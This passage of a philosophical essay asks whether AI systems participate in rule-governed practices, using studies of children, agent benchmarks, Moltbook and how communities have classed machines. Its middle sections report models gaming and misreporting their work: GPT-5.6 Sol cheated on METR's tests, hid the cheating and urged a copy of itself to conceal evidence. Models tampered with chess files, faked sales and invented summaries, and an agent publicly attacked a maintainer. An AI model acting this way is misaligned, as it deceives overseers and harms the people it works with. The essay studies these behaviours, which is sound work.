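On the view that competent performance is enough, such tests settle whether a system is a participant. On the view that a participant must answer for its moves, they can only rule a system out. By Schlangen's criterion, participants treat norms as reasons that they can give and dispute, so a system that dropped every answer as soon as someone questioned it would fail, but a system that passed might still have no commitments. On the view that something must be at stake for a participant, we should expect rule-breaking when cheating is rewarded. MacIntyre's child, who plays chess for sweets, has no reason to play fair if he can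 win by cheating, and the same may be true of a system rewarded in training only for results. But fair play wouldn't show that the game matters to the system.

The other two views predict less. The view that participants must share a way of life predicts that an AI system will make mistakes where people rely on things nobody has written down. But a defender can explain any later success by saying that someone has since written them down. Fenoglio denies that behaviour can settle whether a system holds a position in a practice, so on his version of the fifth view, no result counts as evidence either way.

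Hart's marks of accepting a rule are a better guide for experimenters. People who accept a rule criticise others who break it, intend to follow it themselves even when breaking it would benefit them, and accept criticism when they do break it. Experimenters can look for each of these in a machine. They can also leave a group of machines without a rule and see whether the group comes up with one.

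### When another breaks the rule

The psychologists Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) looked for the first mark in children aged two and three. In the experiments they report in *The Sources of Normativity*, an adult taught each child a simple invented game. After they had played for a while, a puppet asked to join in and then made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it was not a mistake. Children of both ages protested, criticised or taught the puppet more often when it had made a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly.

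The control condition shows that the children didn't simply dislike the movement. Since the game was new to them, they couldn't have learned at home to object to it either. *How to Dax?*, a later study that uses two such games, "daxing" and "baffing", helps to show what kind of mistake is involved. In its warm-up, one puppet draws with a sharp pencil and another tries to draw with a broken one. The broken pencil fails whatever rules anybody has, whereas a wrong move in daxing is wrong only because of how people play daxing. (The study found no relation between how readily children enforced the rules and how much their classmates liked playing with them, so protesting doesn't seem to win a child friends.)

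*Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers an explanation of such protests that doesn't require the child to have any idea of a rule. A child who has seen an action done one way is unpleasantly surprised when the puppet does it another way, and also expects to miss out on some approval or warm feeling. By this age, some children have discovered that words like "no", "stop" and "must" make other people change their behavior, and they may use these words to get the familiar routine back. The article treats this as more likely than the child understanding a rule, because the child has seen only one person perform the action and has no evidence that anyone else does it that way. It suggests testing the two explanations by making the puppet's right and wrong actions equally familiar.

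However, even infants seem to have part of the richer idea. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen when something surprises them. The infants showed surprise when a group rejected someone who behaved like everyone else or welcomed someone who behaved differently. So they expect approval to go with conformity before they start objecting when others break rules. This could still be an expectation about what usually follows what.

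The dispute about children matters for machines because sceptics say much the same about both. A three-year-old's "No!" may be just a word the child has learned to use because it works, so pointing out that an LLM learned to criticise does not set it apart from the child. A sceptic who doubts only the LLM has to explain what the child's protest has that the LLM's criticism lacks.

*NormGym* (2026) is the closest counterpart to an invented game for AI agents. It places a newcomer in a simulated community whose members pursue their own goals under an unstated norm. While doing its own task, the newcomer has to infer the norm from what the others do and from the public sanctions that follow any breach, including its own. The 50 norms concern access, the order of procedures, conduct relative to other agents, and the sharing of resources. They are deliberately arbitrary, so that an LLM can't succeed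 just by recalling human customs from its training.

This improves on tests that ask an LLM whether one should jump a queue. But the children learned the rule and then applied it to the puppet, and this concerns only the learning. A newcomer that learns which actions bring sanctions and avoids them might be like Holmes's bad man, who also pays close attention to what gets people punished.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), several LLM agents compete for rewards, for example by trying to attract the most engagement. Their instructions include norms, such as a ban on posting toxic content, and agents can report each other. In the simplest version, the system always removes a reported agent, which earns nothing from then on.

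In such a setting, one agent's gain is another's loss, so an agent has a reason to make reports that look like sanctions whether or not its rivals have done anything wrong. The child has no such reason to correct the puppet. It would be better evidence that an agent treats the norm as binding on others if it reports breaches when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and does not report innocent rivals.

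Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for criticism outside the laboratory. Moltbook is a social network that opened in January 2026, where AI agents post, comment and vote, and humans are only supposed to watch. The data covered 14,490 agents, 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. About 18% of the posts contained instructions to others. Most comments were neutral, but warnings made up a larger share of the comments on these posts than on other posts. Insults were rare throughout.

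Manik and Wang take this as a sign of norms emerging without human oversight, but their method makes that hard to establish. They identified instructions by words such as "run" and "must", and warnings by words such as "unsafe" and "risky". Readers have more reason to use the word "risky" when replying to a post about running a program than to one about consciousness, whether or not they are enforcing a norm. Developers also train LLMs to warn people about unsafe actions, so the warnings may result from that training. The children in the puppet experiments, by contrast, objected to breaches of a rule they had learned a few minutes earlier.

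### When rule and goal part

The argument from conformity to participation relied on a system's goal, such as checkmate, to explain why the system follows the rules in new cases. We can tell whether a system has such a goal only when it could get the reward without achieving what the reward was for.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR normally estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it, that the model completes half the time. It counts as cheating any behaviour that improves the score by exploiting faults in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some cases the model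 got at hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

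METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, but the gap between the first and the last, a factor of about 24, is still informative. A long record of solved software tasks is equally consistent with aiming at working software and aiming at a high score, just as a thousand chess games may fit two different aims. A person who looked only at the scores would have seen such a record and might have inferred that the model was aiming at working software. The difference between the two aims became visible when the model found a way to score without solving the task.

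The model may not have known what the task disallowed, and METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for hiding the cheating, though. METR noted, from its own observations and from incidents that OpenAI shared with it, that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and that in some incidents it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. This suggests that the model knew there was a rule, but not that it accepted the rule. In Hart's terms, it resembles the bad man, who knows the rules without accepting them, more than someone who misread the instructions.

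METR also explains why good behaviour would be hard to interpret. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. It observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the environment in which METR was testing it. A would-be treasurer who notices the camera above the cash box will leave the money alone whatever he is like. (OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that their review changed none of its conclusions.)

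In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, told LLMs to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some reasoning models tampered with the record of the game when they couldn't win by playing.

If checkmate was the goal, these models failed to reach it, because moving pieces around in a file doesn't checkmate anyone. The instruction was to win, though, and a literal-minded assistant might have taken the task for a computer puzzle. That is a fair excuse for cheating, but it does little to support the claim that the model was playing chess. A chess engine would never have done this, because it searches only legal moves. The LLM could do it because it had a wider choice of actions, and that wider choice also gives a player the chance to follow a rule on purpose.

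Because a single chess set-up may be a special case, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, a sales agent can reach its quarterly quota only by recording sales that don't count. In another, a customer service agent can improve its ratings by sending the feedback link less often to angry customers. Every leading model they tested exploited at least some opportunities in most of the settings. Grok 4, from xAI, did so most often and two Claude models from Anthropic least often, though all these models have since had successors.

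Their result on training is the most interesting one for the comparison with MacIntyre's child. They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by rewarding it for results, largely on maths and coding problems. The second model exploited its task more often in every pair, with a relative increase of between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This is roughly what one would expect if rewarding the child with sweets teaches the child to pursue sweets. But the researchers point out that some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat at all, so part of the increase may come from greater ability.

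They also told models explicitly not to use the particular exploit, and the exploit rate fell for every model except one that had cheated little to begin with. The rate dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but changed much less in the coding settings. Unclear instructions therefore probably caused some of the earlier exploits, and a system that stops doing something when told not to is at least sensitive to the rule. The remaining exploits are harder to excuse, though a coding model may have failed to see that the ban covered what it was doing.

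These results weaken the claim that aiming at the goal of a practice is enough to make a system follow its rules. The models may still have been taking part in the practices. A salesman who invents a sale is still a salesman, though a dishonest one, and his colleagues would hold the fraud against him because they count him as a salesman.

### When someone challenges the answer

Two of Nishimura-Gasparian's settings also test how a model responds to a challenge. In one, the model has three attempts to solve a programming problem, and after each attempt it sees which tests its code failed. One test expects a wrong answer. A programmer who was sure of the solution could say the test was wrong, and the model could at least decline to submit any code. Instead, models often wrote code that also passed the faulty test. On the easier problems, this was among the most common exploits in the study.

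The model may have had a reason to give in, since a test is also evidence of what the client wants. That reason doesn't apply in the second setting, where the model has to summarise several articles and the file for one of them is empty. A program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format, and the model has this information. Models sometimes made up a summary of the missing article. When the instructions said that they could skip a task they couldn't do, the rate of made-up summaries fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. So the models could detect that something was wrong, though a clerk who found an empty folder wouldn't normally need permission to mention it.

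Some experiments test whether a chatbot gives up right answers when a user disputes them. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) asked three chatbots questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers. In about 44% of cases, a chatbot moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in about 15% it moved from a right answer to a wrong one. The first figure is weak evidence of willingness to accept correction unless the chatbot also keeps its right answers under the same pressure, because a chatbot that tends to agree with whoever spoke last will also drop many wrong answers. Objections that cited a source were the most likely to make a chatbot abandon a right answer. This weakness is understandable, since people also defer to citations they haven't checked. The chatbots tested were from 2024, and newer ones may well be firmer.

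Asking what someone means is another part of what Schlangen calls repair. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) had a simulated user reveal a task's instructions bit by bit instead of all at once. Performance fell by 39% on average. The models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then build on their guesses, where a person might have asked a question. A defender can say that developers have trained chatbots to answer promptly because users dislike questions. That may be right, and if so, the failure is a habit that other training could change and doesn't show that an LLM can't ask.

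A participant who gives reasons should presumably give the real ones. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer after the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. In the rest, the reasoning usually presented the answer as if the model had reached it by thinking about the question.

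People also sometimes explain their choices with reasons that didn't cause them. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, and explained their choice by its quality. We still take the shoppers to be capable of giving reasons. For Brandom, a reason has to support the claim, and the speaker has to stand by it, but it needn't be what caused the speaker to make the claim. Chen's result is therefore less damaging than it first appears to the idea that LLMs can answer for their moves.

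Asking a system may not reveal whether it does what a rule requires *because* the rule requires it. If a model says it declined to share a file because the policy forbids sharing it, the explanation correctly justifies declining, but the policy may have played no part in the model's decision.

### Names that nobody chose

People supplied the rule in all these experiments, so a sceptic can say that any respect for rules the systems show comes from us. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025) describes an experiment in which the researchers supplied no rule.

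Their experiment is a *naming game*. A typical group had 24 agents, all running on the same LLM, and a list of ten letters to use as names. In each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent could remember only its last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a group.

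If two agents choose at random from ten letters, they match one time in ten, so each can expect

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−50) = −35 points.

If everybody uses the same letter, each agent gets 100 points every time, whichever letter it is. No agent can see what the others are doing, and no reward depends on the whole group agreeing. The groups still settled on a single letter with all four LLMs in the study. With three of the LLMs, they did so within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents were similarly fast.

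In one version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent that matched in its first encounter kept its letter in more than 99% of cases. An agent that failed to match switched to the other agent's letter in about 97% of cases. Letters that a few agents have matched on therefore spread to the agents they meet.

The groups also preferred some letters to others, even when single agents tested with an empty memory did not. One LLM chose M 51% of the time in its first encounter, which is consistent with chance, but 56% of the time by the third. The increase came from how agents reacted to repeated failure. Agents that failed with M and then with Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while agents that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45%.

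Finally, the researchers took groups that had long agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The minority needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the LLM and on whether the group had settled on the letter it tended to favour. In similar experiments with human groups, the threshold was about 25%. Groups running on one LLM abandoned the less favoured letter even when no such agents were added.

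Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents created anything. They object first that the simulation program instructs agents to keep the last word that matched, which makes agreement trivial, and second that LLMs have been trained on the scientific literature about such games. They described the game to 14 LLMs and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the right strategy, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents might therefore just be reproducing what they learned from that literature.

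Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that keeping a successful word explains how a pair agrees, but not how a group does. If every agent kept the first word that worked, different pairs would settle on different words and the group would never agree. The LLMs that Barrie and Törnberg questioned recommended this strategy because they treated the game as having only two players. The agents in the experiment soon abandoned it. When there were two letters to choose from, an agent that had matched once and then failed to match its next partner usually switched. A group that was reproducing a memorized outcome would also have ignored the minority that refused to switch.

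This seems a good answer to the objection that the agents knew the outcome in advance. It doesn't show that they would behave this way without having been trained on text about people who coordinate. Barrie and Törnberg concede that experiments on humans have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to play coordination games as the theory predicts.

### Whether these are norms

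Even if the agents did create a convention, a norm requires more. *Technohybridism* (2026) sets out the usual definitions. For the philosopher David Lewis, a convention is a regularity that persists because people expect each other to conform to it. For Cristina Bicchieri, also a philosopher, a norm exists when people prefer to conform provided that they expect others to conform and that they believe others expect them to conform and may punish them if they don't.

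Two friends who always meet at the same café have a convention. If one of them goes to a different café, the only penalty is that she drinks her coffee alone. If she had promised to come, her friend could also complain that she *ought* to have been there. The naming game has only the first kind of penalty. An agent that picks a different letter from its partner loses 50 points, but no agent can blame it. The letters are therefore conventions at most. They may not even be that, because the agents think they are playing with one partner and have no expectations about a group. Flint Ashery and colleagues define a convention as the outcome that everyone expects, but an agent can expect the letter M from its next partner without knowing that a group exists.

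Moltbook seems a more likely place to find norms, since its agents can address each other in words. For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected a month of activity by about 148,000 agents and looked for norms in 189 of Moltbook's topical communities. They grouped similar posts and had an LLM judge whether each group followed a clear pattern. By this method, 130 communities had at least one norm.

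However, a recurring pattern of posts is only a regularity, and that alone does not make it a norm. Feng and colleagues checked their judge against posts that carried a machine-readable signature, and it did very well. This shows that the judge can recognise a template, but not that it can identify a norm.

In their second analysis, Feng and colleagues looked for something closer to a norm. The posts with the signature came from a scheme for trading tokens, and they flooded the network. On 9 February 2026 alone there were 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. In 160 communities unrelated to trading, the researchers found 886 posts that discussed the flood in ordinary language. Of these, 305 complained about it, 217 of them strongly. Some complaints came from communities that the flood had never reached.

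This is the evidence about AI agents that comes closest to the children's protests. The agents criticised others for something that didn't belong, sometimes when it hadn't harmed them. But the internet is full of complaints about spam, so an LLM that reads about a flood of identical posts is likely to produce a similar complaint. The children, by contrast, protested about a game they had never seen before. Also, 581 of the 886 posts mentioned the flood without objecting to it.

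Criticism also has to reach someone to uphold a norm. On Moltbook, about two-thirds of posts received no comments, and only 3% of the pairs of agents that interacted commented on each other's posts. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested more directly whether agents respond to approval. They divided each agent's posts into successive batches and found that the next batch was no more similar to the posts that had earned the most votes than to those that had earned the fewest. The results looked the same when they shuffled the votes at random. Agents' later posts also did not become more like the posts they had commented on.

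Feng and colleagues, however, report that agents respond strongly to rewards. After their most popular post, agents tended to post more, and their posts had less to do with the interests they had declared. The two findings may be compatible. Li and colleagues looked for movement towards what other agents approve of and didn't find it, but posts can move away from an agent's declared interests without moving in that direction. Feng and colleagues also found a slight drift from declared interests over agents' first week, so votes may not have caused the change that followed popular posts. Approval upholds a standard only if it brings members' conduct closer to that standard. Votes are also a crude form of criticism, and an agent could ignore them and still respond to a reasoned objection.

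It is also unclear whether these studies describe the conduct of the agents or of the people who run them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write files setting their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. If an agent scolds another for spamming, its owner may have told it to dislike spam. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to use the regularity of posting to separate agents that people were directing from those that ran by themselves. A security breach that took the site offline on 31 January provided a check on this method. About 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular habits, compared with 37% overall, as one would expect if people were directing them. The posts that made Moltbook famous, in which agents claimed to be conscious or founded religions, came overwhelmingly from accounts with signs of direct human prompting.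 Among the agents that ran by themselves, mutual replies were 23 times rarer than in human social networks.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers about 185,000 agents and 19 million comments, finds many of the statistical regularities seen in human communities. This similarity can't settle the dispute over norms, because people who had stopped caring about each other's opinions might show the same regularities. Bicchieri's definition suggests a more informative experiment. If agents follow a rule because they believe others expect them to, then changing only that belief should change their behaviour. A researcher could tell some agents that their community no longer minds a certain kind of post and see whether they begin to write it. But agents that did so might only be obeying the latest description of their situation, so the researcher would also want to check whether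 they object when another agent breaks a rule that is still in force.

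## How human communities have classed capable machines

A chess federation that receives an entry from a computer program has to accept or refuse it before the tournament, whether or not philosophers agree on what participation requires. Journal editors and volunteer software maintainers have faced similar choices. The decisions these groups made, and the reasons they gave, are evidence of what communities demand beyond competence.

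### A beginner in Boston

In January 1967, Mac Hack, a chess program Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played in the Massachusetts Amateur Championship in Boston. It scored half a point in five rounds. Chess for All Ages (2017) quotes a report from the time describing the program as a beginner that found a couple of pretty combinations but was very weak in the endgame. Its provisional rating was 1239.

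The program could enter because a chess body had made it an honorary member. Krakauer, who recalls the tournaments at first hand, names the Massachusetts State Chess Federation, and thinks that this also made the program a member of the United States Chess Federation. *MacHack Attack*, an article on chess.com, mentions only an honorary membership of the national federation, in 1967. The computer itself was at the other end of a telephone line. A human representative read its moves from a teletype, moved the pieces and typed in the opponent's replies. (Krakauer remembers somebody who took the teletype for the chess player and asked where he could buy one.)

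By the end of the year Mac Hack had played 18 tournament games, winning 3, drawing 3 and losing 12, so it can't have earned its membership by playing well. According to the report of the time, the hope was that it would play regularly so that its strength could be compared more accurately with that of humans. That comparison required real games. When a human player lost to it in a rated event that spring, he lost in the same sense as he would have lost to a human opponent.

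The program's weakness probably helped it gain entry. A modern engine would win every weekend tournament it entered, and engines now have their own championships, so greater competence has meant less access to human tournaments. This shows that organisers consider more than competence when deciding whom to admit. It doesn't refute the view that competent performance is enough to count as playing chess, because that view isn't about admission to tournaments.

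### What "honorary" withholds

On 15 March 2016, the Korea Baduk Association gave DeepMind's program AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, the highest professional rank in Go (*baduk* in Korean). AlphaGo was then leading Lee Sedol, who held the same rank, by three games to one. According to *Google's AlphaGo gets 'divine' Go ranking* (2016), a report by the news agency AFP, the association used the certificate, numbered 001, to praise the program's "sincere efforts" to master Go's Taoist foundations and a level of play "close to the territory of divinity". A spokeswoman said many people had received honorary amateur certificates, but no person or machine had received an honorary professional one before.

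An honorary title usually goes to someone whose competence in the field nobody has examined, as when a university makes a novelist a doctor of laws. AlphaGo's competence was beyond doubt, but because its title was honorary, it received nothing else that comes with the rank. A Korean professional normally qualifies by competing against other candidates, may then enter professional tournaments, and must follow the association's rules or face discipline. AlphaGo's certificate did not subject it to that discipline. DeepMind retired the program from competition in May 2017, so nobody had to settle whether the title would have let it enter a tournament.

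Mac Hack's membership was also honorary, but it allowed the program to enter tournaments. That made it more useful than the other program's honour, even though Mac Hack lost most of its games. Still, it is hard to imagine either program voting on a federation's rules or appearing before a disciplinary committee.

The phrase "sincere efforts" is odd, since a sceptic would deny that AlphaGo was sincere. Someone who holds that a participant must have something at stake will call the phrase a courtesy, and is probably right. If the association had thought that AlphaGo was sincerely trying to master Go, it would have had less reason to write "honorary" on the certificate.

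### A gold-medal score and no medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, has treated the validity of a solution as separate from the status of whoever produced it. In July 2025 its coordinators marked a Google DeepMind model's solutions by the same standards as the pupils' and confirmed a score of 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Gregor Dolinar, the contest's president, said the organisers could not vouch for the methods behind AI results, but that correct proofs are valid whether students or AI models produce them.

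The model received no medal because medals are only for contestants, who must be under 20, not yet at university and members of a national team. A mathematics professor who handed in six perfect solutions wouldn't get one either. The exclusion therefore follows from the contest's purpose, which is to encourage young people, and is not a judgment about whether the model can do mathematics.

In 2026 an AI entrant won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, in which competitors estimate the probabilities of future events and earn points for accuracy once the outcomes are known. Since it could win, the AI was a full competitor, at least for scoring. Forecasters don't need to give reasons, because their estimates can be compared with the outcomes.

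### Who can sign a paper

Scientific journals have been much stricter than the organisers of games. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, holds that AI tools cannot be listed as authors. The American Mathematical Society adopted this position, which its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* dates to February 2023. COPE reasons that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" and that, as "non-legal entities", they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Human authors may use the tools but must disclose how.

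COPE's second ground is legal, so a legislature could remove it. A "Chartered Autonomous Entity" of the kind that Leibo and colleagues describe could own a copyright and sign a licence. COPE's first ground seems more lasting. *Authorship and AI Tools*, from the American engineering society ASME, states its consequence, which is that authors are fully responsible for everything in a manuscript, including the parts that a tool produced.

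But journals do publish papers by people who died before submission, even though a dead author can't answer a reader's letter, correct a figure or sign a licence. An editor would say that the author took responsibility for her work while she lived, and that her co-authors now vouch for it. This is reasonable, but it means that an author need not be able to take responsibility at submission, provided that she once could and somebody else does now. An AI tool's co-authors can also vouch for its work, so the rule against listing it as an author depends on the requirement that an author was once able to take responsibility.

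Being answerable isn't enough for authorship either. A head of department who signs a paper she had no part in can answer for it, but editors regard her as a guest author who should not be listed. Roughly, an author must have done a substantial part of the work and must stand behind it. AI tools increasingly meet the first condition.

In October 2025 the computer scientist James Zou and colleagues organised a conference, Agents4Science, that required each paper to have an AI system as its first author, which COPE forbids. AI systems also reviewed the submissions, and human experts then judged the highest-rated ones. The organisers wanted to see in the open how well AI systems do research, at a time when bans on AI authorship gave people a reason to hide how much a system had contributed.

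The Agents4Science and COPE policies conflict less than they seem to, because authorship combines credit with responsibility. Agents4Science gave AI systems the credit, but people still submitted the papers, and a reader who found an invented reference would presumably write to a human co-author rather than to the AI system listed first. COPE withholds the credit too, because a journal author who gets credit also takes responsibility.

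### Bots with operators

Bots have done a large share of Wikipedia's routine work for two decades. They revert vandalism, repair links and sort articles into categories, and some have made millions of edits. The English Wikipedia's bot policy requires an operator to describe the bot's task to a group of experienced editors, who normally ask for a trial before they approve it. The operator must show that the bot is harmless and useful and that other editors agree the task is worth doing. Approval covers only that task. If the bot damages articles, the operator must repair them, and an administrator may block the bot in the meantime.

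A wiki bot has an account, a user page and an edit history, as human editors do. But its operator is responsible for its edits, and other editors take their complaints to the operator.

Wikipedia's rules are much looser for people than for bots. Anyone may correct an article without approval, a trial or registration, and most regular editors use pseudonyms. So the community relies on being able to argue with people, warn them and eventually block them, rather than requiring them to be traceable before they edit. Editors can also argue with, warn and block an account run by an LLM agent, and the agent will reply. The rules for bots may be stricter partly because bots are fast, and a faulty one can quickly damage a thousand articles.

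### A small repair to matplotlib

Volunteers review proposed changes to Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In *The Agentic Smack-Down*, Fuqua describes how an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change on 10 February 2026. The change replaced one function with another in three files, to save perhaps 25 microseconds each time. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, learned from the account's website that the account belonged to an AI agent and closed the proposal. Willison (2026) reported that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice and used the slogan "Judge the code, not the coder."

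That slogan is a fair summary of the view that competent performance is enough. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives several reasons for not judging the code alone. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, to spare its volunteers work. This task was also labelled "good first issue", which marks small jobs for newcomers. He had spent longer finding, measuring and describing the improvement than he would have needed to make it himself. He did so to give a beginner a chance to learn and perhaps to stay, and he thought this effort was "wasted on ephemeral AI agents".

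The maintainers later discussed the proposal and decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the hardware to be worth having, and they would have rejected it from anyone. The dispute is therefore not quite a case of good code refused because of its author. But Shambaugh closed the proposal before that discussion, so his reasons still show what he wanted from a contributor.

The written policy was less explicit than his account suggests. Under Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* in November 2025, people who used AI as an aid had to make sure they fully understood their changes and could explain why they were correct. The guide had no clause about agents acting alone. An agent that could explain its own patch well might have claimed to satisfy that wording, and the maintainers would then have had to decide whether it understood anything. As of June 2026, the guide avoids that question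 by forbidding bots and agents to open proposals or post comments themselves. It also makes contributors responsible for all their contributions, "as with any tool".

In his reply to the agent, Shambaugh also wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. For days nobody could find that person. The operator eventually came forward, but anonymously, so the project still had no identified person to whom it could apply this rule. The operator described the episode as a kind of social experiment. By this account, the operator had mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had not read the post before the agent published it. The operator left the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh gives odds of 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human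 was pretending to be an AI.

In his reply, Shambaugh addressed the agent directly. He asked it for patience, told it that attacking a maintainer in public was wholly inappropriate, and said this would normally lead to an immediate ban. These are Hart's marks of upholding a social rule, and people don't ordinarily direct them at a tool. The agent later published an apology. Shambaugh may have been writing mainly for people following the thread and whoever had set the agent up. Even so, he found it natural to reproach the agent and hold somebody else responsible in the same message.

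### Which demand explains the decisions

| Case | Role granted | Role refused | Ground given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack, 1967 | Honorary member, entry to tournaments | Ordinary membership | None recorded; people hoped to measure its strength |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Honorary ninth dan | Ordinary professional rank | "Sincere efforts" and near-divine play |
| Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | Official marking of solutions | Contestant, medallist | Contest is for school pupils |
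| Metaculus Cup, 2026 | Competitor and winner | None in the scoring | Accuracy of forecasts |
| COPE, since 2023 | Tool that authors must disclose | Author | Cannot take responsibility; not a legal entity |
| Agents4Science, 2025 | First author, reviewer | Final judge of the best papers | Finding out how well AI does research |
| Wikipedia's bot policy | Editor for approved tasks | Editor without an operator | Operator must answer for the edits |
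| Matplotlib, 2026 | Tool of a human contributor | Contributor in its own right | Reviewers' time, responsibility, newcomers' learning |

Performance explains the honours and the scores, but few of the other decisions. Mac Hack was admitted despite a losing record, and the Olympiad withheld its medal from a model with a gold-medal score. Performance alone determines the decision only in the forecasting tournament, where competitors contribute nothing but a list of numbers that can be scored against what happens.

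None of these bodies said its reason was that a machine has nothing at stake. One could argue that COPE implicitly relies on this idea, because taking responsibility means having something to lose, but the legal half of its argument would apply equally to a machine that cared a great deal about its papers.

Accountability explains these decisions better. COPE and Wikipedia give it as their reason, and matplotlib gives it as one of its reasons. It also fits the more permissive decisions about chess and forecasting, where little needs answering for afterwards and a human is usually available to answer for what does. Mac Hack's representative, for example, sat at the board and could have dealt with a complaint from the opponent. Communities seem to readily let a machine do the work if a person answers for it or nobody has to, but refuse it positions whose holder must answer in person.

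Accountability can't explain why some projects keep AI out of tasks meant for newcomers. Under matplotlib's current guide, the maintainers will close an AI-generated proposal for a "good first issue" even if a responsible human submits it. The *Policy on generative AI* of silx, another Python project, makes the submitter responsible for all AI-generated code but still forbids AI on easy tasks, because their value is that a human learns by doing them. This fits Lave and Wenger's account of apprenticeship. Easy tasks train new developers much as sewing buttons and cuffs trains apprentice tailors, and the maintainers want the newcomers to become skilled. In this one respect, the view that participants must share a way of life predicts the decision better than its rivals do.

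Communities that require a human to answer for a program's contributions ask little of people themselves. A pseudonymous stranger may edit Wikipedia or propose a change to matplotlib, then disappear the next day without answering for anything. If accountability were the whole reason for the rule, these communities would presumably demand it of strangers too. They may presume that a human can answer until shown otherwise. Or the real reason may be workload. Fuqua quotes another maintainer, Hoffmann: "agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". A program can write proposals faster than volunteers can read them, and requiring a human to stand behind each one slows it down. On this explanation, accountability works partly as a filter, much as a small entry fee discourages people from entering a competition a hundred times.

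The evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The eight cases are ones that attracted attention, not a representative sample, and people's stated reasons aren't always their real ones. A better test would be a project with plenty of reviewers and no beginners to train. If its members still turned away agents that had no operator, accountability would be the more likely reason.

### Why the decisions may be wrong

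Even a complete explanation of these decisions would show only what communities demand, and those demands may be wrong. In 1967, an official of the Boston Marathon tried to pull Kathrine Switzer off the course because women were not allowed to run. Many officials justified the rule with a factual claim, that women were physically unable to run that far. Switzer finished the race, and the claim was false no matter how many officials believed it.

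COPE's first ground is also partly a claim of fact, since it is about what AI tools *cannot* do. It may well be true of current systems, but the agreement of many publishers doesn't make it true. The second ground, that AI tools are not legal entities, is true, but it describes what others have decided about them. Similarly, a publisher in nineteenth-century England who refused to sign a contract with a married woman because she couldn't hold property would have described the law correctly, but would have learned nothing about her ability to keep a contract.

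A community can also make a good decision about a machine without settling whether the machine takes part in the practice. Matplotlib's maintainers have limited time and want to train beginners, which are good reasons to turn an agent away whether or not it takes part in programming when it writes a patch. The federation that admitted Mac Hack had a good reason too, although it had probably never considered whether a program that lost 12 of its 18 games was playing chess.
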